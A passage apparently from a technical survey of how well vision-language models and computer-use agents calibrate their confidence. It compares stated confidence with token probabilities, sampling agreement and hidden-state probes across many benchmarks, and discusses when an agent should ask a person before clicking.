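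Asking for three guesses, each with a probability, barely improved the 7B model's ECE (0.462) and slightly worsened the 72B model's (0.447). Showing the model its finished solution in a new turn and asking for a confidence score reduced the 72B model's ECE to 0.402. With o1, the same prompt barely lowered the ECE (from 0.265 to 0.252) but raised the AUROC from 0.669 to 0.740, which is more useful for deferral.

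None of these prompts brought either Qwen model's ECE below 0.36. Choosing a different model made much more difference than changing the prompt.

### Newer frontier models

Calibration figures for newer models come mostly from hard benchmarks. Moonshot AI's *WorldVQA* (2026) tests whether a model can name specific things in pictures, including rare ones. According to The Decoder's *Best multimodal models still can't crack 50 percent*, Gemini 3 Pro got 47.4% right, Moonshot's own Kimi K2.5 46.3%, Claude Opus 4.5 36.8% and GPT-5.2 28%. *Introducing WorldVQA* reports that every model was overconfident and that Kimi K2.5 had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), at 37.9%.

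The Decoder also reports that Gemini 3 Pro stated a confidence of 95% or more in over 85% of cases. At most 56% of those answers were right, even if they included every right answer the model gave. An agent with these scores that acted whenever its confidence was at least 95% would act more than 85% of the time, and at least 44% of those actions would be wrong.

These errors may have more to do with rare facts than with images. On *MSQA* (2026), a text-only test of little-known cultural facts, GPT-5.2 had an ECE of 34.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 39.1%. On the four-option text questions of *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a smoothed version of ECE was only 0.059 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.115 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model with low calibration error on ordinary questions can still be poorly calibrated on unfamiliar ones, where an agent most needs to ask a person.

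Wang and Rambow (2026), in *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a task that doesn't depend on rare knowledge. The model sees 12 to 18 pictures and has to find the dog, basket or abstract shape that a partner has in mind. Given a full description taken from a conversation between two people, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly 87.5% of the time and GPT-5.5 65.8%. When the models had no description and had to ask yes-or-no questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell to 56.7% and GPT-5.5's to 59.7%.

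The models stated lower confidence when they started with less information, but it was still usually too high. The overconfidence was worst when they had only a vague description or none, so their confidence was the least reliable sign of whether they had enough information when they most needed to ask. They rarely changed an answer after getting more information. GPT-5.4 changed its answer six times, never to the right picture, and its confidence rose by 11.2 points on average.

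Groot and Valdenegro-Toro wondered whether GPT-4 was better calibrated than its rivals or just right more often. In Wang and Rambow's results, more accurate models almost always had lower ECE, with a rank correlation of −0.96 between accuracy and ECE. This would be expected if the models all state similarly high confidence and differ mainly in how often they are right. More reasoning effort modestly improved the calibration of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, with little further gain from medium to high effort.

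### Findings from small open models

Ding, Ni and Bi (2025), in *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?*, directly compared stated confidence with two other signals in three smaller open models, which had 7 to 16 billion parameters. The internal signal came from the probability of the tokens in the answer. For the sampling signal, they drew ten more answers and checked how many agreed with the first. They then converted each signal into a verdict of "confident" or "not confident", and counted the verdict as correct if it was "confident" and the answer was right, or "not confident" and the answer was wrong.

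The table averages the share of correct verdicts over three sets of image questions.

| Model | Stated with the answer | Stated in a second turn | Stated as a probability, fitted threshold | Token probability, fitted threshold | Agreement of samples, fitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
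| DeepSeek-VL2 16B | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

For LLaVA and DeepSeek, stated confidence looks much worse than token probability and agreement, but most of the gap comes from how the thresholds were set. The researchers fitted thresholds for those two signals on held-out questions, but used the models' own "certain" or "uncertain" without adjustment. When the models wrote a probability instead and the researchers fitted a threshold to it too, about three-quarters of the gap disappeared.

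High scores in this test can also mislead. LLaVA answered only about 9% of the questions correctly on Dyn-VQA, the hardest of the three sets for it. Labelling every answer "not confident" would therefore have scored about 0.91, while agreement between samples scored 0.90.

The sampling signal did worst on Qwen, which tended to repeat the same wrong answer. Also comparing its answer with those of the other two models raised the average from 0.55 to 0.68. A developer who relies on agreement may therefore gain more from adding a second model than from sampling the first one more times.

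On Dyn-VQA, Qwen was confident but wrong in 13.5% of cases when it gave its confidence with its answer, and in 67.1% when it was asked for its confidence in a second turn. Warning it that it would be punished for confident mistakes raised the rate from 13.5% to 20.8%. The same warning reduced overconfidence in the 72-billion-parameter version, so the warning may increase overconfidence only in small models. Xuan and colleagues saw no such harm from a second turn, though their prompt asked for a number and let the model reason first.

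One result from Ding and colleagues seems to conflict with IsoBench. Qwen and DeepSeek answered fewer questions correctly when part of the question was an image than when it was all text, but more of their verdicts were correct (0.76 against 0.70 for Qwen). The models got most of these questions wrong, so extra caution improved the score. When the whole question was inside the image, the extra caution disappeared and Qwen was wrong but confident 36.9% of the time, which fits the rise in ECE on MMMU-Pro.

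Some small models state almost the same confidence for every answer. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), Qwen2-VL's stated confidence on clean images had an AUROC of 0.49, while an internal signal reached 0.92 on the same answers. The reliability diagrams for stated confidence and the internal signal looked alike. One model in *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) had an excellent ECE of 0.011 for its stated confidence, but an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.95 for its internal signal. A nearly constant score stays calibrated only if accuracy also stays nearly constant. When the first paper darkened the images severely, the ECE of stated confidence rose to 0.650.

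### Judging before the evidence is complete

In all these tests the image usually contains what the model needs, but a robot working beside a person may have to predict the person's next action before it begins. Du, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation*, tested such predictions with first-person kitchen videos from two datasets, EGTEA Gaze+ and EPIC-KITCHENS-100. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite only the frames before an action started. Five times per clip, the model listed ten likely next actions with a confidence for each.

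They compared the confidence from a single run with the confidence from three ways of combining the five lists. The first takes a vote at each rank and uses the share of runs that agree as the confidence. The second weights the votes by stated confidence. The third, pairwise ranking, fits a score to each action based on how often it ranks above the others.

| Confidence in the first guess | Accuracy, EGTEA | ECE, EGTEA | Accuracy, EPIC | ECE, EPIC |
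|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 16.0% | 0.240 | 2.6% | 0.250 |
| Vote | 16.2% | 0.601 | 3.0% | 0.598 |
| Weighted vote | 16.2% | 0.618 | 3.1% | 0.626 |
| Pairwise ranking | 15.1% | 0.698 | 2.6% | 0.638 |

Combining the runs barely changed the accuracy and made the calibration much worse. If the calibration error is nearly all overconfidence, the five runs agreed on their first guess in EGTEA about 76% of the time, but that guess was right only 16% of the time. The model kept giving much the same wrong answer, although the frames often left several actions possible. These results come from one lightweight model, and a stronger one might do better.

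Du and colleagues also measured calibration for the whole list by comparing the average of its ten confidences with how often the list contained the true action. For pairwise ranking, the error was 0.387 on EGTEA but only 0.027 on EPIC. The low EPIC error is probably a coincidence. Pairwise ranking scores add up to one over all the actions, so the average over a list of ten is always close to 0.10. The list contained the true action 48.7% of the time on EGTEA and 12.4% on EPIC, and the reported errors are almost exactly the differences between these rates and 0.10.

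In a test of selective prediction, a simulated robot acted on its first guess only if its confidence in that guess passed a threshold. Pairwise ranking had the worst expected calibration error (ECE) for first guesses, but as the threshold rose, its accepted guesses stayed more accurate than those of the other methods. It also accepted fewer guesses than they did.

In one example with a threshold of 0.39, pairwise ranking left only "remove food", which was wrong. The vote left three candidates, including the right one, and a robot could have offered the person all three as options. In the single run, no action passed the threshold, so the robot would have had nothing to do or to ask about.

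## Why is stated confidence weak when the evidence is an image?

Stated confidence can guide deferral only if it falls when something has gone wrong. An image may be unreadable, or the model may describe it wrongly or reason badly from a correct description. Researchers have deliberately caused each of these failures, and in most of the tests stated confidence responded weakly.

### When the image gets worse

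Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, added increasing amounts of noise to the part of each image that the answer depended on. Accuracy fell sharply, but average confidence barely changed. This confidence was an internal signal, computed from how sharply peaked the model's token probabilities were, averaged over the whole response.

They also damaged MathVision's images in four ways and measured how much Qwen2.5-VL-7B's confidence changed, both before and after applying a training method meant to fix the problem.

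| Damage to the image | Change in confidence before training | Change in confidence after training |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | −0.32 | −1.39 |
| Part of the image covered | −0.24 | −1.13 |
| Different viewpoint | +0.09 | −1.29 |
| Mosaic | +0.11 | −0.86 |

The scale is logarithmic, so −0.32 is not a drop of 32 percentage points. Before training, two kinds of damage slightly raised the model's confidence.

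The training used reinforcement learning on 1,936 questions, each with an image and a noisy copy of it. Write *C* for the confidence on the original image, *C*′ for the confidence on the noisy copy and *C̃* for a normalised version of *C*. The reward for confidence is

$$R = \alpha \tanh\big(\beta (C - C')\big) + s\,\tilde C,$$

where *s* is +1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. The first term rewards the model for being less confident about the noisy copy. The second rewards high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones.

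After this training, confidence was several times more sensitive to image damage, but most of the overconfidence remained. On undamaged images, ECE fell only from 0.646 to 0.622, and AUROC rose from 0.548 to 0.594. Du, Wang and colleagues also report that accuracy on MathVision rose from 23.0% to 42.4%, but training alone brought it only to 26.4%. The rest of the gain came from a procedure that samples eight answers, weights them by confidence and has a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, criticise them and vote.

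Stated confidence is weak evidence because it may not fall when a poor image makes a model less accurate. In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) gave GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus photographs with five levels of noise, blur or JPEG compression, and checked more than 3,700 answers by hand. On easy questions, accuracy slipped as the damage increased, while confidence stayed fairly stable. On hard questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy widened for all three models. When asked what was on a sheep, GPT-4V named the tag on its ear with 95% confidence. When the photo had some noise, it answered that there was nothing unusual, also with 95% confidence.

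Confidence did fall in some cases. As blur increased, Claude ended up placing a bridge in Kyoto at Lake Como in Italy, and its confidence dropped, though never below 60%. The models sometimes refused to answer when the images were most damaged. The accuracy figures exclude these refusals, but a refusal is useful for an agent because the developer's program can turn it into a question for the user. The image sets were small (36 easy questions and 29 hard ones), and all three models are now old.

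The most extreme case is Qwen2-VL-2B in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*. The model had to name the dish in 100 food photographs, choosing from four options. Its average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 across clean images and eighteen combinations of damage type and level. Its accuracy was 0.99 on clean photos but 0.22 on severely darkened ones, which is no better than guessing. Token probability, which predicted errors well on clean photos, was also unreliable on the darkened ones. It fell by only 0.057, and its AUROC of 0.62 was not clearly above chance.

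In the paper, recalibrating on clean images made calibration worse on the darkest ones. The model was nearly always right on clean images, so a stated confidence of 0.90 was too low, and the temperature fitted to those images raised it to about 0.99. This cut the ECE on clean images from 0.090 to 0.002 but increased it on the darkest ones from 0.650 to 0.756. A developer who calibrates an agent only on good screenshots risks the same result when it receives a bad one.

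### When the reasoning or the answer changes

A model's confidence in an answer should depend on the answer, but Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, found that in text-only models it hardly does. They had Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B generate up to 30 answers to each question, then compared the confidence each model would state for pairs of those answers. For many pairs, the difference was close to zero.

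Telling Gemma to consider its answer raised the AUROC on trivia questions only from 0.527 to 0.539. Fine-tuning it to state higher confidence for a right answer than for a wrong answer to the same question raised the AUROC to 0.774. On logic questions, which were not included in the training, the AUROC reached only 0.578. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), which also studied text-only models, found that confidence does depend on which answer the model has chosen, but very little on whether that answer is correct.

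Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, extended this work to images. They divided a model's response, which they call a trajectory, into a description of the image, a chain of reasoning and an answer. They mainly compared Qwen3-VL-4B with a version that Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, trained to state calibrated confidence. This version gives separate scores, from 0 to 10, for the description and the reasoning. Yang and colleagues used the probability that the model gave to each of the eleven possible scores, which reveals smaller changes than the written score does.

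The first test replaced one part of the response and left the others unchanged. It measured the change in confidence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. A divergence of 0.1 or less counted as almost no change. The table gives the share of comparisons with almost no change on four sets of mathematical questions.

| Part replaced | Qwen3-VL-4B | After calibration training |
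|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

These figures probably overstate the problem, because the test can miss sizable changes in confidence. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of stating a confidence of 9 and a 10% chance of stating 2, and a replacement changes these chances to 60% and 40%. Its average confidence falls from 8.3 to 6.2, but the divergence is only about 0.09, which the test counts as almost no change.

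Sometimes confidence should also stay the same. The model that wrote the replacement descriptions had instructions to keep them consistent with the image, and two accurate descriptions deserve equal confidence. Comparing answers presents a similar problem. If one of five candidate answers is right, six of the ten possible pairs contain two wrong answers, and a model that correctly gives both low confidence will show no change. The test can't distinguish such a model from one whose confidence doesn't depend on the answer.

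The second test hid some or all of the model's description and reasoning from it while it stated its confidence. The hidden words kept their place in the text, but the model could not use them. It could still see the image, the question and the answer. Confidence fell modestly as the hidden share rose from 0% to 75%, then rose at 100%. If the model based its confidence on its reasoning, hiding all of it should have had the largest effect. Perhaps the model takes reasoning with gaps for a faulty argument, but judges the answer against the image when it has no reasoning to read, though the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

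The third test used the models' expressions of doubt, such as "wait", "let me recheck" and "I made a mistake". At least one appeared in 22.5% of the base model's responses and 57.2% of the trained model's. Yang and colleagues cut each response just before the expression of doubt and again at the end of that sentence, and measured confidence in the final answer at both points. The two values differed by no more than 2 percentage points in 78.5% of cases for the base model and 49.0% for the trained one, and neither model's confidence fell systematically. In one example, the base model expressed doubt six times, reached a wrong answer and stated 9 out of 10 confidence in it.

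Hesitation should not always lower the model's stated confidence. If the model writes "wait" and then corrects a mistake, its final answer is more likely to be right. But if confidence closely reflected the reasoning, six hesitations before a wrong answer should have affected it at least slightly.

### The Trajectory-Grounding Score

To measure whether confidence moves in the right direction, Yang and colleagues define a Trajectory-Grounding Score (TGS) in two forms. Let *μ* be the model's average confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The first form compares confidence with the model's own description and reasoning visible (*τ*) and fully hidden:

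$$\text{TGS-self} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mu(\tau) - \mu(\tau_{\text{hidden}})\big].$$

If confidence averages 0.85 with the reasoning visible and 0.80 without it, TGS-self is 0.05. A value near zero means the reasoning has little or no net effect on confidence, and a negative value means hiding the reasoning raises confidence.

The second form, TGS-pair, compares a good response with a copy that contains one mistake:

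$$\text{TGS-pair} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mu(\text{good}) - \mu(\text{bad})\big].$$

A larger model wrote the good responses after being given the correct answer. The mistake is a false detail in the description (such as a wrong colour or count), an error in the reasoning, or a wrong answer. The researchers used ten benchmarks to make about 18,300 pairs for each kind of mistake, and averaged the scores for the three kinds.

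| Model | ECE | AUROC | TGS-self | TGS-pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.432 | 0.537 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| The same, after calibration training | 0.116 | 0.764 | −0.012 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.402 | 0.561 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| The same, after calibration training | 0.081 | 0.768 | −0.018 | 0.065 |

The training greatly improved both ECE and AUROC, but it made the model's confidence depend less on its own reasoning. The negative scores are small. The 95% interval runs from −0.037 to 0.013 for the 4B model, so its score may well be zero, and from −0.029 to −0.005 for the 8B model. The training seems to have removed what little influence the reasoning had, without creating much of an opposite effect.

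A model can become well calibrated by learning how often it is right on each kind of question, without examining its reasoning. Suppose it answers 90 of 100 questions about bar charts correctly and 30 of 100 about geometry. If it states 0.9 for every bar chart and 0.3 for every geometry problem, its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.81, higher than either trained model's. But among the bar charts alone its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help find the ten wrong answers. An agent that learned confidence this way could give higher scores on shopping pages than on harder spreadsheets, but its scores wouldn't show which of its clicks on a shopping page was wrong.

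Yang and colleagues believe this happened in the trained models. Their results fit the explanation but do not prove it, since the models could instead be judging each finished answer without using the reasoning that led to it.

Mistakes in the description of the image had the least effect on confidence, for every method compared and at both model sizes. These mistakes weren't unusually hard to spot. Another model, InternVL3.5-8B, picked out the faulty version in 75.5% of description pairs, 72.0% of reasoning pairs and 72.8% of answer pairs.

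Part of the weak effect may be reasonable. In a description pair, the reasoning and the answer stay correct, so a model rating its answer has good grounds to remain confident. This doesn't apply to the models with calibration training, because for them the researchers used the separate visual score, which is meant to rate the description. A likely reason for the weak effect is that an arithmetic slip is visible in the text, whereas the model can detect a false detail in a description only by comparing the text with the picture again. An agent that swaps the labels of "Cancel order" and "Cancel item" in its description makes this kind of mistake, and everything it writes afterwards can be consistent with the false description.

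All of this evidence comes from models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, and most of it comes from mathematical questions. InternVL3.5-8B had similarly low scores (0.046 for TGS-self and 0.069 for TGS-pair), but its language component is also a Qwen model. Outside researchers cannot hide parts of the reasoning inside a closed model such as o3, so the findings may not apply to it.

### One number for two kinds of mistake

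With an image, a low confidence score can reflect doubt about what the model saw or about what it concluded, and the two don't always match. When the model that Xiao and colleagues trained gave its description a confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, its confidence in its reasoning ranged from 0.1 to 1.0. When its confidence in its reasoning was at least 0.9, its confidence in its description ranged from 0.3 to 1.0. A combined score of 0.5 could therefore mean that the model is confident in what it saw but not in its reasoning, or the reverse.

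Asking a model for a separate visual confidence score does not ensure that the score is informative. Xiao and colleagues labelled 1,000 responses by hand according to whether the model had seen the image correctly. Without their training, Qwen3-VL-4B gave high visual confidence to correct and incorrect descriptions alike. Training a model to state two scores, but rewarding it only for how well the combined score matched the correctness of its answer, did not help either. The AUROC was 0.682, compared with 0.694 for a single score, and the ECE was 0.164, compared with 0.167. The visual score became informative only when training also rewarded the model for matching that score to a separate estimate of how strongly the description depended on the image.

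How to combine the scores is another problem. VL-Calibration uses the harmonic mean of the visual score *v* and the reasoning score *r*,

$$\frac{2vr}{v+r},$$

which stays close to the lower of the two. Scores of 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.45. But scores of 0.8 and 0.8 give 0.8, and if the description is right 80% of the time and the reasoning from a right description is also right 80% of the time, both are right only 64% of the time. VL-Calibration can learn to compensate, because its training compares the combined score with the model's actual accuracy. A developer who merely prompts a model for two scores has no such correction, and multiplying them would be safer.

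### Answers that do not need the image

A model can often answer a question about a picture from the question's wording and general knowledge, such as the fact that bananas are usually yellow and stop signs are usually red. Researchers call these expectations language priors. They can lead the model to a correct answer, but also to a confident answer when the image shows something unusual or nothing at all.

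Xiao and colleagues removed the images from problems in DynaMath, a benchmark of visual mathematics, so that Qwen3-VL-4B could no longer solve them. The model's average stated confidence was 0.926 with the images and still 0.698 without them. After calibration training, it was 0.834 with the images and 0.218 without them.

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred only the part of the image that the question was about. In six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, next-word probabilities hardly changed in 40–97% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. On 83 images where blurring had little effect on the model's output, a simple classifier could still detect the blur with 72–79% accuracy from the output of the image encoder, which converts a picture into a form that the language component can use. The model's most likely word changed in only 2–11% of the same cases.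 Information about the blur was therefore available to the language component but seldom affected the answer.

This insensitivity is only sometimes a sign of error. On a benchmark that asks whether objects are present, Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong on 10.5% of the images where blurring changed its output least and on none of those where it changed most. On a benchmark of fine visual details, it was wrong on 15% of the images where its output changed least and 25% of those where it changed most. Still, a useful confidence score should be related to whether the answer depends on the image, and stated confidence barely was. On the object questions, its correlation with sensitivity to the blur was between −0.08 and 0.05 for all six models.

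Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, got better results without using stated confidence. They trained a small classifier on a model's hidden states to give lower confidence when a solid black image replaced the real one. Averaged over five models, it had an AUROC of 0.786 and an ECE of 0.071, the best of the eight methods they tested. The hidden states apparently contain information about reliability that is missing from the model's stated confidence.

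### Stock numbers and the wording of the prompt

Models also tend to state the same few numbers. Qwen2-VL-2B's score was almost always 0.90, so a threshold of 0.85 would let nearly every action through and a threshold of 0.95 would stop nearly every one. Even if a model uses the whole scale from 0 to 10, the scale is too coarse for the shop example, where the threshold was 0.96 and the agent could act only when it stated 10.

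In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), four models judged whether images presented as legal evidence were real or synthetic. Their average confidence was between 6.4 and 6.8 out of 7, compared with 5.18 for humans. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it stated a confidence of 5, but only 29% of the time when it stated 7. Qwen3-VL's accuracy fell from 66% to 21%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 72% to 55%. A system that accepted only GPT-5.1's most confident judgements would be wrong 71% of the time, and would send the more accurate ones to a person. The models could distinguish real from synthetic images better than their verdicts suggested, so they may have favoured one verdict too much and been most confident when they gave it.

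The prompt also affects stated confidence. Qwen2.5-VL's confident mistakes rose sharply when Ding and colleagues asked for its confidence in a second turn. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* tried three prompts on a second model, SmolVLM, and the best produced a readable number in one of five attempts. Its prompt for Qwen2-VL included worked examples, which may have encouraged that model's constant answer of 0.90. A threshold fitted with one prompt is therefore unlikely to suit another, so a developer who rewrites the prompt should collect new calibration data.

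### Does useful confidence have to come from the reasoning?

Confidence can help a model decide when to defer even if it doesn't depend on the reasoning. The trained 8B model had an AUROC of 0.768 on the ten benchmarks, enough to catch many errors, even though hiding its reasoning did not lower its confidence. Ignoring the reasoning might even help, because a separate assessment could catch a mistake that the reasoning makes look convincing. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that text-only models form their stated confidence after answering, by separately assessing how well the answer fits the question.

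This defence works as long as new cases resemble the ones the model learned from. Yang and colleagues also tested the trained models on two benchmarks outside the main ten: GQA, with questions about everyday photographs, and MM-Vet, which mixes several visual skills. Training worsened the 4B model's ECE from 0.200 to 0.223 on GQA and from 0.317 to 0.352 on MM-Vet. It improved the 8B model's ECE from 0.338 to 0.246 on GQA and from 0.405 to 0.344 on MM-Vet, but these gains were much smaller than on the main benchmarks. AUROC changed by no more than 0.012 at either size, so the large gain in telling right answers from wrong ones had disappeared. An agent has the same problem with a new kind of screen, because it has had no chance to learn how often it is right there.

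The defence also fails when an agent gets a bad screenshot of a familiar page. Suppose an agent is right 97% of the time on order pages and has learned to state 0.97 for them. It then gets a screenshot taken before the page finished loading, and can only guess between the two buttons. If it bases its confidence on the kind of page, it still states 0.97 and clicks, because the threshold is 0.96. A wrong click loses 100 minutes, so the expected loss is 50 minutes, and asking would have reduced it to 4.

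Confidence can catch this case only if it depends on the image, whether or not it also depends on the written reasoning. VL-Calibration's fall from 0.834 to 0.218 shows that training can create some of this dependence, but a missing image is the easiest case, since an ordinary program could detect it. A pop-up that covers one button label is harder. Qwen3-VL-8B's output stayed almost the same in only 6% of cases when Zhang blurred the whole image, but in about 42% when the blur covered just the part that mattered.

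## Which signals show that a click is likely to be wrong?

A developer who runs an open model can check a click using the model's token probabilities and hidden states, or run the model again to see whether it clicks in the same place. On open models, several of these signals separate right clicks from wrong ones much better than the model's stated confidence does. Most of them are unavailable to a developer who uses a commercial model through an interface.

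### From a click to a score

Suppose the agent in the shop has chosen "Cancel order" and written x = 700, y = 430. The simplest internal signal is the probability that the model gave to those six digits, multiplied together. If each digit had a probability of 0.9, the product is about 0.53. This isn't the chance that the click is right, since many other points on the same button would do equally well. Entropy also takes in the digits that the model could have written but didn't. If *p*(*d*) is the probability of digit *d* at some position, the entropy there is

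$$H = -\sum_d p(d)\,\ln p(d).$$

It is 0 when the model is certain of the digit and 2.30 when all ten digits are equally likely.

For a sampling signal, the developer runs the model five more times with some randomness and counts how many clicks land near the original. If three land on "Cancel order" and two on "Cancel item", the agreement is 3/5. Semantic entropy began as a measure for text, where it groups answers that mean the same thing in different words. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, adapt it by grouping clicks that land within 50 pixels of each other. If group *j* holds a share *q*ⱼ of the clicks, the semantic entropy is

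$$-\sum_j q_j \ln q_j,$$

which is 0.67 for the split of three and two, and 0 if all five clicks fall into one group. *SafeGround* (2026) measures how widely the clicks scatter over the screen.

Grouping clicks by their distance on the screen is a crude substitute for grouping them by meaning. If "Cancel item" is only 45 pixels below "Cancel order", clicks on the two buttons fall into one group, and the semantic entropy is 0 even though the agent's clicks are split between them. Clicks that land far apart may also have the same effect. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Click, Wrong Box*, had a program click all over the pages of a test shop and record what happened. For 27.5% of the targets, some other element did the same thing, as when a product's picture and its title open the same page. An agent that alternates between the two looks uncertain even though every click is right.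 The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that semantic uncertainty is harder to apply to actions than to text.

Hidden states are the long lists of numbers that a model computes on the way to its output. A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state *h* and predicts whether the click is right. The simplest probe is a logistic regression fitted on a calibration set, as in Platt scaling. It has a weight for every number in the hidden state, whereas Platt scaling has one weight for a single score. SAPLMA uses a small neural network instead of logistic regression.

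A distance score measures how far a hidden state lies from those of clicks known to be right. With *μ* as their average and Σ as their covariance, which describes how they vary, the Mahalanobis distance is

$$D(h) = (h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu).$$

A hidden state can be far from the average for reasons unrelated to error. The relative version therefore subtracts the distance to a broader background set, and this correction is essential.

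### The place of a digit

Ordinary entropy treats every digit alike. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 stretched over a screen 900 pixels high, changing the hundreds digit of *y* by one moves the click 90 pixels, probably onto another button. Changing the units digit by one moves it less than a pixel. In *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?*, Li and colleagues therefore weight each digit's entropy by its place value *v* (100, 10 or 1). They call the result Place-Aware Coordinate Entropy, or PACE:

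$$\mathrm{PACE}_\alpha = -\,\frac{\sum_k v_k^{\alpha}\, H_k}{\sum_k v_k^{\alpha}},$$

where *k* runs over the digits of both coordinates. The minus sign makes a higher score mean more confidence. With *α* = 0 this is the plain average of the entropies, and with *α* = 1, the standard setting, the hundreds digits carry about 90% of the weight.

The difference shows in two clicks by EvoCUA-8B, an open agent, in the statistics program Stata. (The tens values below follow from the figures that Li and colleagues give for the other digits and the averages.)

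| | Hundreds | Tens | Units | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right click | 0.19 | 1.75 | 2.29 | 1.41 | 0.35 |
| Wrong click | 2.06 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 1.90 |

For the correct click, the model was almost certain of the hundreds digit but gave nearly equal probability to all ten possible units digits, where an error would hardly matter. The plain average rates this click as more doubtful than the wrong one, and the weighted average reverses that order. P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being true, was 0.98 for both clicks.

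Li and colleagues compared PACE with twelve other signals on ScreenSpot-Pro, the set of tasks in professional software. One of the twelve is the Peak Sharpness Score, from *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness* by Tao, Wang and colleagues. Li and colleagues compute this score from the gap between the two most likely digits at each position. The table gives the AUROC of seven signals.

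| Signal | EvoCUA-8B | MAI-UI-8B | UGround-V1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 to 10 | 0.395 | 0.423 | 0.463 |
| P(True) | 0.435 | 0.760 | 0.736 |
| Average token probability, whole reply | 0.764 | 0.723 | 0.816 |
| Scatter of ten repeated clicks | 0.724 | 0.673 | 0.810 |
| Peak Sharpness Score | 0.826 | 0.718 | 0.824 |
| Plain average of coordinate entropy | 0.847 | 0.759 | 0.876 |
| PACE | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.900 |

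All three agents tended to state higher confidence for wrong clicks than for right ones, which made stated confidence worse than guessing. PACE did best and needs no extra runs, while measuring the scatter of clicks takes ten. Much of PACE's lead comes from ignoring the rest of the reply, where the wording can vary without moving the click. Place weighting added 0.022 on average, though EvoCUA-8B's gain of 0.010 could be due to chance. Place weighting helped more on the everyday screens of ScreenSpot-v2, adding 0.066 on average over eight agents, but MAI-UI-8B still reached only 0.596.

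With the shop's original costs, the agent should act alone only when it is right more than 96% of the time. Among the tenth of ScreenSpot-Pro clicks that PACE rated highest, EvoCUA-8B was right on 97.7%, MAI-UI-8B on 88.0% and UGround-V1-7B on 82.1%. Among the top fifth, EvoCUA-8B's accuracy fell to 93.2%. With a 96% threshold, EvoCUA-8B could therefore make about a tenth of its clicks without asking, while the other two agents would have to ask about nearly every click.

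These figures may even be too favorable. Li and colleagues report the score that a perfect ranking of EvoCUA-8B's clicks would get. That score depends only on accuracy, and it implies that the agent was right on about 55% of the clicks they ranked, compared with 35.2% over the whole benchmark. A likely reason for the difference is that they ranked only clicks with exactly three digits in each coordinate, which would leave out many of the failures.

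PACE also requires a model to write each digit of a coordinate as a separate token and to use a fixed scale. On a 924-by-2,100-pixel phone screen, UI-TARS-1.5 wrote four digits, and the thousands digit was nearly constant because of the screen's shape. Giving that digit the most weight improved AUROC by 0.020, while leaving it out improved AUROC by 0.061. The weighting made results slightly worse for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which writes pixel positions that depend on the image's resolution.

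A target near a round number could cause false alarms. If the model splits its probability between x = 499 and x = 501, the uncertainty appears in the hundreds digit, though the two points are only two units apart. PACE is better suited to catching large mistakes. For EvoCUA-8B's misses of at least 150 pixels, it scored 0.920, compared with 0.858 for the plain average, but for misses under 50 pixels the plain average scored higher (0.832 against 0.789).

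### Twenty-seven methods on open models

The agents in that comparison are similar in size and write coordinates the same way. Kumar and colleagues built a benchmark, ARGUS, to find out whether a signal that works for one agent also works for others. They tested 27 methods on two general models (Qwen2.5-VL with 7 and 72 billion parameters) and two models specialised for screens (UI-TARS-1.5-7B and POINTS-GUI-G-8B). Besides ScreenSpot-V2 and ScreenSpot-Pro, they used OSWorld-G, which covers desktop tasks, and UI-Vision-EG, where finding the right element takes more reasoning. They trained the probes on a fifth of each dataset, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with 50 random splits.

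One method uses attention scores to carry uncertainty about earlier words over to the digits that depend on them. Two others reword the instruction or slightly alter the image and check whether the click moves. For each kind of method, the table shows the AUROC of the best one on each dataset, averaged over the four datasets.

| Kind of signal (number of methods) | Qwen 7B | Qwen 72B | UI-TARS | POINTS |
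|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states: probes and distances (5) | 0.825 | 0.831 | 0.830 | 0.835 |
| Token probability and entropy (5) | 0.797 | 0.750 | 0.746 | 0.726 |
| Repeated clicks (6) | 0.773 | 0.692 | 0.800 | 0.650 |
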